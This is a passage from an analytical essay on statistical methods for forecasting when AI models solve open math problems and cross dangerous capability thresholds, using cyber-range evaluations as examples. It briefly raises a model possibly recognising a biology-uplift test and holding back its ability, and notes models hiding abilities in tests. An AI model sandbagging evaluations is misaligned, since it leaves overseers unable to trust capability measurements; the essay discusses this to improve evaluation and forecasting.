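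The new hazard depends on how many of the 100 were still open in June. The table assumes all of them were open throughout.

| Period | Problems solved | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2025, average | at most 31 | at most about 0.01 |
| Best single year before 2026 | 4 | 0.04 |
| June to early December 2026 | 32 | 0.77 |

If the 100 include everything solved since 1992, as few as about 69 were open in June, and the latest hazard was about 1.25. Either way, the latest hazard was about 20 times that of the best earlier year and at least 70 times the long-run average.

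The ranking uses the number of papers that mention each problem. If that number includes papers written after a problem was solved, the ranking favours problems that AI has just solved, which inflates the count. This could plausibly explain a few of the 32, but hardly a rise from less than one.

### Age or calendar date?

The solved problems had very different ages. Erdős made his conjecture about the unit distance problem, on how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, in 1946, and an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with internal Claude models on 20 November 2026. Both problems were solved in the same year, so the chance of a solution seems to have depended on the calendar date rather than on how long a problem had been open.

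A survival curve by age hides a sudden rise in the rate at which problems are solved. Suppose mathematicians posed 50 problems in 1946 and another 50 in 1996, and solved them at a constant hazard of 0.01 a year until mid-2026. About 60 would still be open. If the hazard then rose to 0.77 a year, AI would solve 19 of them in six months. But a constant hazard fitted to the whole record would rise only from 0.010 to 0.015, because the record contains about 4,000 problem-years from before the change. That fit would give a median wait of 47 years for the remaining problems, compared with 11 months at the new rate.

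The remedy is to let the hazard λ depend on the calendar date. A problem that comes under observation on date a and leaves on date b contributes the factor

λ(b)^δ × exp(−∫ₐᵇ λ(c) dc)

to the likelihood, where δ is again 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise. If the hazard is constant within each year, its estimate is the solve rate for that calendar year, as described earlier for benchmarks.

Date a should be when the problem joined the list, which may be long after someone posed it. This is called delayed entry. *TCS500 benchmark* (Koucký and Rozhoň) lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and records the earliest public date found for each solution. Every problem should therefore enter on 1 January 2026. The years before that don't count, because a problem solved in 2015, for example, could not have joined the list.

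Including those years can make the estimated hazard far too low. Suppose a list like this has 500 problems with an average age of 20 years, and models solve 50 of them, evenly spread over the first year. The problems were open and under observation for a total of 475 problem-years, so the hazard is 50/475, or 0.105 per year. Adding the 10,000 problem-years from before the list existed would lower it to 0.005.

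The clock also affects how much a long wait reveals about p. Suppose 10% of conjectures are impossible to settle and the others have a hazard of 0.01 a year. The chance that a conjecture still open after a century is one of the impossible ones is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−1))

or 23%. At a hazard of 0.77, just three years without a solution would raise the chance to 53%. These figures assume that all solvable conjectures are equally hard, which they aren't. But they show why a century of failure by people with weaker tools is weak evidence that a problem is impossible.

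Measuring time by calendar date doesn't guarantee that the new rate will last. Models will probably solve the easier problems first, and the hazard among the rest may then fall. If the curve levels off with 40% unsolved, that could be the limit of current models only, and the next generation might solve more. A forecaster can reduce this problem by estimating separate hazards by subject and difficulty. Erdős problems, for instance, are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have suited language models better than other fields.

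A benchmark's age matters more than a conjecture's, because designers usually aim a new benchmark just beyond what current AI models can do. Time since release is therefore worth including as a property in the statistical model, with calendar time still as the time scale.

### How many problems did the models attempt?

A count of solved problems is little help in estimating the hazard unless we know how many the models attempted. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a large set of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 372 problems with results, or 9.3% of those attempted, in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of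 another 27%. If only full solutions count, the success rate was about 5.9%.

Partial results are common enough to matter in other lists too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking made by language models, marks 243 of its 500 problems as open with some subcases solved.

Other attempts on open problems also have a known denominator:

| Attempt | Problems tried or listed | Solved |
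|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and colleagues, January 2026 | 700 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, around August 2026 | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 (5.9%) |

The first two rows are Erdős problems reported by Quanta Magazine. The rows don't form a trend, even though the percentages suggest rapid improvement, because the problems and the effort spent on them differed. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%, far above the October figure.

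FrontierMath: Open Problems is better suited to tracking progress because its list is curated and stable. Epoch AI built it partly to provide a "denominator", according to *About FrontierMath*. The count of three solved problems comes from a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, which adds that they were mostly among the less interesting ones. The comment predates the October release, so the current number may well be higher. Epoch AI also sorts the problems by significance, up to breakthroughs that most mathematicians would want to know about. A forecaster could then estimate a hazard for each level, although with 50 problems in total the estimates would be rough.

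The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no result are censored observations, cut off after fairly little effort. Leech and colleagues estimate that each published result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. One exception was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. It left open the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the location of all such zeros. A forecast that the full hypothesis was therefore out of reach would have been proved wrong within seven weeks.

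### Many solutions from one model

Standard error bars assume that each solution is independent evidence. But the October results came from one model, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them took a single prompt to a single AI agent. If OpenAI had finished that model six months later, hundreds of solution dates would have moved together.

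Some solutions also depend on others or share methods with them. The proof for Hilbert's tenth problem over fractions uses two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it. After the unit distance result, mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 problems are open, and the chance of solving each one is 2% in an ordinary year but 29 points higher, at 31%, in the one year in ten when a much better model arrives. The average chance is 4.9%. If the solutions were independent, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of

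√(100 × 0.049 × 0.951)

or about 2.2. But a better model raises the chance for every problem at once. This adds 100² × 0.087² to the variance, where 0.087 is the standard deviation of the yearly chance, and the standard deviation of the count rises to about 8.9. A forecaster who assumed independence would consider 30 solutions in a year practically impossible, when something like it should happen about once a decade.

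The same problem affects the hazard of 0.77 estimated from the 32 solutions. Treating the solutions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 1.09. If they came in four equal batches, each due to one new model, there would be only four independent events, and the interval would widen to about 0.3 to 2.1.

To allow for this, a forecaster can resample whole model releases instead of individual problems when calculating error bars. The forecaster can also use a shared frailty model, which adds a random effect that raises or lowers the hazard of every problem exposed to the same release. Both methods need results from many releases to work well, and a single wave of solutions provides only a few.

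Benchmark solve dates also aren't independent, since one strong model can pass the threshold on several benchmarks in a day. The earlier estimate that a study would need about 65 solved benchmarks to detect a doubled hazard assumed independence. If models always solved benchmarks in batches of three, the study would need about 195.

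## Which methods fit a dangerous capability threshold?

A crossing model fits a dangerous capability threshold best. It extends a trend in ability to the threshold, treating both as uncertain. Forecasters also need interval censoring, because evaluators test AI systems only occasionally. Survival curves are less useful, because AI crosses each threshold only once and there are few similar thresholds to learn from.

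A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers promise stronger safeguards for models that reach it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's process. The company defines a threshold, matches it to a score on a set of tests, and prepares safeguards on a schedule based on forecasts of when models will reach that score.

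Errors in such a forecast have unequal costs. If the warning comes a year early, the developer has wasted some effort. If it comes a year late, a dangerous model may have been in use for a year without the right safeguards. The evidence is also lopsided. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, if the evaluators didn't manage to bring it out. (Evaluators call this bringing-out elicitation.)

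### How developers define a crossing

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare how three developers word their thresholds. OpenAI has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0, from February 2026.

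OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, so a model that crosses it can't later fall back below it. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm, which also depends on how many attackers can use the model. The same model could be below Google DeepMind's threshold while only vetted customers have access, and above it once anyone can download it. A trend in test scores can't predict who the developer will give access to, so forecasts based on these trends work better for thresholds based on ability.

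Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every developer could adopt. Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks uses The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs it. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The model may use at most 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes), with fixed software and a preset number of attempts.

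The proposal requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so the requirement adds nothing. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs.

Ten runs are also too few to show that a model is below the threshold. A model that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of failing all ten, and evaluators would need 29 runs to get that chance below 5%. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate under 5% for two models that failed all ten of their runs, but at 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only rates above 26%.

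For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's best score had risen 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

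This threshold can only detect an acceleration after it has happened, and a developer can avoid triggering it by delaying a release. A gain of 25 points in 100 days would be 5.6 times the trend. If the developer held the model back for another 20 days, the same gain would be 4.6 times the trend and wouldn't count. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would prefer to use the date training finished, but outsiders often don't know that date without an audit.

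They could not set a usable threshold for biological weapons. They found no test that is hard enough for current models, validated by outsiders and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack. No statistical method can estimate when models will cross the threshold until someone defines it.

### Dating a crossing from two models

If no model could do a task at time L and some model could do it by time R, the crossing is interval-censored and contributes S(L) − S(R) to the likelihood, where S is the survival function. A real example is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol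 never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault.

AISI published these results on 1 December 2026, but OpenAI's models could solve the range before then. The relevant date for each model is when it first existed, not when it was tested.

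| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Early August | OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra before its release |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the results |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol as High for cyberattacks. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) gives Astra's release date, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports the delay. Based on public releases, the crossing falls between 9 July and 3 September. If the version of Astra that OpenAI was testing in early August could already solve Zero Energy, the later date moves about a month earlier. A forecaster who used AISI's publication date would be almost four months late,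 which is longer than METR's time horizon now takes to double.

The left end may be too late as well. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that by 23 July OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than Sol, and that both models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model wasn't Astra. If it already existed on 9 July and could solve Zero Energy, the crossing happened before the interval begins. A safe left end would be the last day on which Sol was OpenAI's best model, but that date isn't public.

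So testing public releases tends to put both the start and the end of the interval for a crossing too late. The interval also covers only OpenAI's models. AISI hasn't yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, and one of them might have been able to solve it earlier.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately. If starting without one proves harder, the first solution under that condition will be a new event with its own date.

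### Turnbull's estimator

With several crossings, a forecaster can estimate a survival curve from the intervals. The standard method, which Bruce Turnbull published in 1976, extends Kaplan–Meier from exact times to intervals. Here are four invented cyber milestones, with times in months since evaluators introduced each one.

| Milestone | Last month when no model could do it | First month when some model could |
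|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 14 | not yet |

The method first finds the periods where the intervals overlap most. Months 3 to 6 fit A and B, months 6 to 9 fit B and C, and only the period after month 14 fits D. It then gives each milestone a weight of one and divides that weight among the periods the milestone fits, in proportion to their current estimated probabilities. It repeats this until the estimates stop changing. B's weight ends up split equally between the first two periods, so each gets 1.5 of the total weight of 4, or 37.5%, and the period after month 14 gets 25%.

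The estimated share not yet crossed is therefore 62.5% at month 6 and 25% at month 9. Treating the month of the first success as the exact date would give 75% and 50%, which are too high. Turnbull's estimator can't show when the curve falls within each period, and it assumes that the timing of the tests is unrelated to the timing of the crossings. That is doubtful if developers ask for extra tests when they suspect a model is dangerous.

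For a single threshold the method is no help, since any curve that falls entirely between L and R fits equally well.

### When a failed test proves little

The left end of an interval relies on a failed test, which is weaker evidence than a success. Thesis9 notes that AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Each of Sol's runs is itself a censored observation, because it shows only that the model needed more than it was given.

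Time limits can greatly affect results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, at least six of the model's 11 solutions would have counted as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so the same limit would have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

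Token limits have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues cite a study in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on The Last Ones by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Evaluators also have less time. Axios reported in July that the period for independent testing before a release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, five days is too short for three runs in a row, so evaluators have little chance to notice a problem with their setup, fix it and try again.

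A forecaster can allow for missed abilities by including the probability s that a test detects an ability the model has. Suppose a test at L fails and a test at R succeeds. Either the crossing happened between them, or it happened before L and the first test missed it. If the two tests err independently and a model never passes without the ability, the likelihood is

s × {S(L) − S(R) + (1 − s)[1 − S(L)]}

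When s is 1, this reduces to S(L) − S(R). With s = 0.7, S(L) = 0.8 and S(R) = 0.5, the part in curly brackets is 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36. The chance that the crossing came before the failed test is then 0.06/0.36, or one in six.

Evaluators can estimate s by retesting old models with better software and larger budgets, then counting how many failures turn into successes. They can rerun just a random sample of the failures. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use sampling to predict how many steps an AI agent will need to finish a task when the budget is too small to let every run finish. They choose runs at random to continue and give each a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. For a cyber test, evaluators might continue five of 20 failed runs, chosen at random, with a larger budget. If two succeed, each counts four times, so an estimated eight of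 the 20 would have succeeded.

Models may also hide what they can do. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models help people plan a biological attack. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the drop may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may instead have recognised the test and held back, in which case larger budgets and repeated runs wouldn't correct the error.

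### When a test no longer rules anything out

Evaluators run into the opposite problem when models improve and tests become too easy. A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if any model above the threshold would do better on it. Shah and colleagues use the term "inability safety case" for the argument that a model needs no special safeguards because it can't do what the harm requires. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, evaluators can no longer use it to make this argument, though even a perfect score doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold.

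Many cyber tests have reached this point. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that it scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85% on these, respectively.

New tests may not help for long. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Sol solved nothing, its successor solved everything, and no OpenAI model in the test had an intermediate success rate that might have served as a warning.

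One way to keep an upper bound is to test a skill that the attack requires. The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of completing each necessary stage, given the stages before it, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% against Sol's 51%. That test is still useful for a threshold that requires attacks on closely monitored networks. The bound is loose, though, because an attacker can try many times and because 52% on a set of exercises isn't the success rate in a real network.

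When tests stop being informative, developers rely on judgement. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Other developers cautiously treat a model as above the threshold when they can't show that it's below. OpenAI did this in August, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

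Precautionary classifications are sensible for safety but can confuse forecasts. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 as a precaution over biological weapons, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5. A forecaster who treats those dates as crossings may date the crossings too early. The date when a developer can no longer rule out a crossing should be recorded as the point where the left end of the interval stops moving.

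Stronger evidence came later for Astra. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if Zero Energy is hardened but not fully hardened. OpenAI's definition uses the word "hardened" without a measurable standard, so when Astra crossed the threshold depends partly on what the word means.

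### The crossing model

A crossing model avoids some of these problems because it can use all the scores before the crossing. It assumes that the ability of the best models follows

ability at time t = a + vt + noise

where a is today's ability and v is the yearly gain. If the threshold is at ability d, the trend reaches it after

T = (d − a)/v

years. Each of the three quantities is uncertain, so the forecaster draws many plausible values of each and calculates T for every combination.

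The Epoch Capabilities Index can serve as an illustration. Its record in November was 174, and the recent trend is 14 points a year. Suppose some dangerous ability corresponds to a score between 185 and 200. These numbers are hypothetical, because nobody has established such a correspondence. The trend would reach 185 in 0.8 years (11/14), in August 2027, and 200 in 1.9 years (26/14), in September 2028.

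The slope matters at least as much as the threshold.

| Points a year | Basis | Years to 185 | Years to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Models that don't reason at length | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 14 | Best scores since September 2024 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 28 | Twice the recent trend | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 43.6 | Anthropic's models up to April 2026 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last slope comes from Anthropic's own version of the index, whose points aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, so that row only roughly shows how a fast period would look.

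The range also depends on the starting point. If the record's lead over the trend was partly luck, it is better to start from the trend's value of about 168, which moves the range to between 1.2 and 2.3 years. But the forecast is for the first crossing by any model, and a model that happens to be above the trend can cross before the trend line does. For example, if a new leading model came out every month and its ability typically differed from the trend by 3 points, there would be about a 60% chance that a model crossed at least a month before the trend line did.

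A general index can also be the wrong scale for a particular danger. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. At 14 points a year, seven months equals about 8 points on the index. A model like Mythos might then reach a cyber threshold at 177 that most models would reach at 185.

Past crossings help estimate d. GPT-6 Astra had an index score of 169 in November, so the score needed for Zero Energy is probably no higher than that, at least for models with a similar mix of skills. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is a lower bound, if its failures reflect a real lack of ability. This is interval censoring again, on a scale of ability instead of time. For thresholds that no model has crossed, past scores give only a lower bound, and the upper bound has to come from expert judgement.

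Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to inputs such as computing power. The crossing model depends on the stronger assumption that progress is steady over calendar time. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its own forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. Forecasters should therefore give real weight to the faster slopes.

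### Choosing a warning date

Since late warnings cost more than early ones, the median forecast is the wrong date to plan for. If each month of lateness costs k times as much as a month of earliness, the date with the lowest expected cost is the one that satisfies

P(T < warning date) = 1/(k + 1)

If being late is as bad as being early, the best date is the median. If being late is nine times as bad, the best date is the one by which there is a 10% chance that the threshold has been crossed.

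In the example, suppose every threshold from 185 to 200 is equally likely, and the slope is equally likely to be 10, 14 or 20 points a year. The median crossing is then in February 2028, about 15 months after November 2026, and the 10% date is in August 2027, about nine months after November 2026. If safeguards take six months to build, the developer should start in February 2027, a year before the median crossing.

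The 10% date depends almost entirely on the fastest slope the forecaster considers plausible. If the forecaster used only the 14-point slope, that date would be about 11 months away instead of nine. Uncertainty about progress is therefore a reason to act sooner, even when it doesn't change the median.

### Combining scores with crossings

The crossing model treats the link between scores and the threshold as given. A joint model estimates that link from data. Medical researchers use joint models when they measure something repeatedly, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and also record an event, such as death. One part of the model describes how the measurement changes, and the other relates it to the hazard:

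h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(γm(t))

Here m(t) is the underlying level at time t, without measurement error, h₀(t) is the hazard when that level is zero, and γ sets how strongly the level affects the hazard. If γ were 0.2 per index point, a gain of 5 points would multiply the hazard by e, or about 2.7.

The results on The Last Ones show why the link is worth estimating. They come from the study by Anterola and colleagues.

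| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Whole attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A forecaster in February who looked only at completed attacks would have seen 25 failures and no trend. The average number of steps completed was more informative, since it had risen by 5 in ten weeks. But a straight line through the two averages doesn't reach 32 until late September, and models completed the attack in April. The line was nearly right about the averages, with a projection of 22 steps in early May. The mistake was to assume that a model completes the attack only when its average reaches 32. Some runs go much further than the average, so a model can complete the attack while its average is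 still well below 32.

A joint model could learn this from earlier tests. With GPT-5.5's results, it would begin to associate an average of 22 steps with a real chance of completion, and it could apply that relationship to the next range. But it would need many such tests to estimate γ well, and the two April models completed the attack at different rates despite having the same average. A joint model can also help with abandoned tests if the measured scores explain why people abandoned them.

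### Borrowing from other milestones

For a new threshold that no model has crossed, the simplest estimate of the hazard is the number of crossings divided by the time observed. That estimate is zero, which, taken literally, means that no model will ever cross the threshold. Pooling avoids this by assuming that similar milestones have similar, but not identical, hazards.

Suppose earlier cyber milestones suggest a hazard of about 0.1 a month, and the forecaster gives this as much weight as two crossings in 20 months of observation. A new milestone has gone six months without a crossing. The pooled estimate is

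(2 + 0)/(20 + 6) = 0.077 a month

The chance of a crossing in the next six months, allowing for uncertainty in the hazard, is 1 − (26/32)², or 34%. If the earlier milestones were given ten times the weight, the estimated hazard would be 20/206, or 0.097 a month, and the new milestone's own record would hardly affect it. The weight should depend on how much past milestones differed from each other, and a handful of cyber ranges is too few to estimate that well.

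Pooling also works in the crossing model, where it is usually more informative. Each milestone has its own difficulty d, but all milestones share one trend in ability. The crossings of The Last Ones in April and Zero Energy by September help to estimate how fast cyber ability is growing. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder but can't quantify the difference, so the two crossings alone don't give a slope. AISI could narrow the estimate of the slope by running older and newer models on cyber ranges of intermediate difficulty.

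Evaluators usually make each new milestone harder than the last, so treating a new milestone as a random member of the same group could make the forecast date too early. A major advance in the models would have the opposite effect.

### A date before which a crossing is unlikely

Planners may need only a lower prediction bound, not the whole distribution of crossing dates. This bound is a time that the crossing will exceed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Candès, Lei and Ren developed a way to calculate such bounds from censored data without a correct model of the waiting times. Lotan and colleagues list this method among those they build on, but they calculate upper bounds on the number of steps an agent needs.

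A record may be short only because observation ended early, so the forecaster chooses a cutoff, say 24 months, and keeps only the milestones that evaluators have followed for at least that long. For each one, the forecaster knows either the waiting time or that it was longer than 24 months. If there are 19 of them and the next milestone is like the others, its waiting time is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth, so there is at most a 5% chance that it will be the shortest. The shortest wait among the 19 is therefore a 95% lower bound on the next one's wait, and the second shortest is a 90% lower bound.

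Milestones that evaluators follow for longer may differ from the rest. The method corrects for this with the same kind of weights used earlier for retired benchmarks. It weights each milestone by 1/P(C ≥ 24), where C is how long evaluators would follow a milestone with its properties. The full method also fits a model that uses these properties to predict a different bound for each milestone. If the weights are accurate, the overall guarantee holds approximately even when that model is poor.

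These bounds require the usual conditions for weighting, and they also assume that the next milestone will resemble past ones. That assumption is hard to justify. If AI progress doubles in speed, a five-month bound based on old milestones may be twice as long as it should be. Lotan and colleagues deal with changing conditions by adjusting their bounds after each task, but they have a long stream of tasks to learn from. There are too few dangerous thresholds for that, and a forecaster would learn that a bound was wrong only after a model had crossed the threshold.

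There probably aren't yet 19 comparable dangerous-capability milestones with good records. Forecasters could use ordinary benchmarks in the same field instead, if they treat the result as a check on the crossing model rather than a guarantee.

### Matching the method to the problem

| Problem in the data | Method | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some milestones not yet reached | Kaplan–Meier or censored likelihood | Observation ended for unrelated reasons | People dropped the hard or nearly solved ones |
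| Only beaten milestones listed | Truncation correction | The list includes all those beaten in the period | It can't show how many take longer than the longest on the list |
| Tests retired because of their results | Weights, or a range of assumptions | The record explains the retirements | Developers act on private scores |
| Some thresholds may be unreachable | Cure model | Observation lasts long enough | "Not yet" looks like "never" |
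| Crossing known only to lie between two models | Interval likelihood or Turnbull | Failed models really lacked the ability | Unreleased models crossed earlier |
| Failed tests may reflect weak elicitation | Likelihood with a detection rate | Someone can estimate that rate | Models hide abilities in every test |
| Scores at a ceiling or floor | Tobit model or a combined index | The trend continues beyond the limits | No test is hard enough to check |
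| Threshold not crossed, but scores rising | Crossing model | Steady progress on the right scale | The slope changes, or the ability departs from the index |
| Scores and a few crossings | Joint model | Scores relate to crossings in a stable way | Too few crossings to estimate the link |
| Hardly any crossings of one kind | Pooling across milestones | Milestones are similar | Each new one is deliberately harder |
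| Planners need an early, cautious date | Lower prediction bound | The next milestone resembles past ones | Progress accelerates |

For a single dangerous threshold, a forecaster would normally start with the crossing model, use interval censoring to fit past crossings, and add a detection rate for failed tests. The other methods depend on the number of comparable milestones.

Most of these methods need information that evaluators have but often don't publish. They should record:

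- the threshold and the rule for passing it, written down before the test, including what "hardened" or similar words mean in practice
- the dates on which the developer finished training the model, first used it internally and released it, as well as the date of the test
- every attempt, including failures, with the time, tokens and money spent and the reason it stopped
- the software, tools, safeguards and starting access, along with any setup errors
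- progress on intermediate steps for each run, not just the average
- the strongest model that failed and the first that passed, run under the same conditions
- results for older models when the test or its software changes
- whether a model demonstrated the ability or the developer merely couldn't rule it out
- which models the evaluators didn't test, and why
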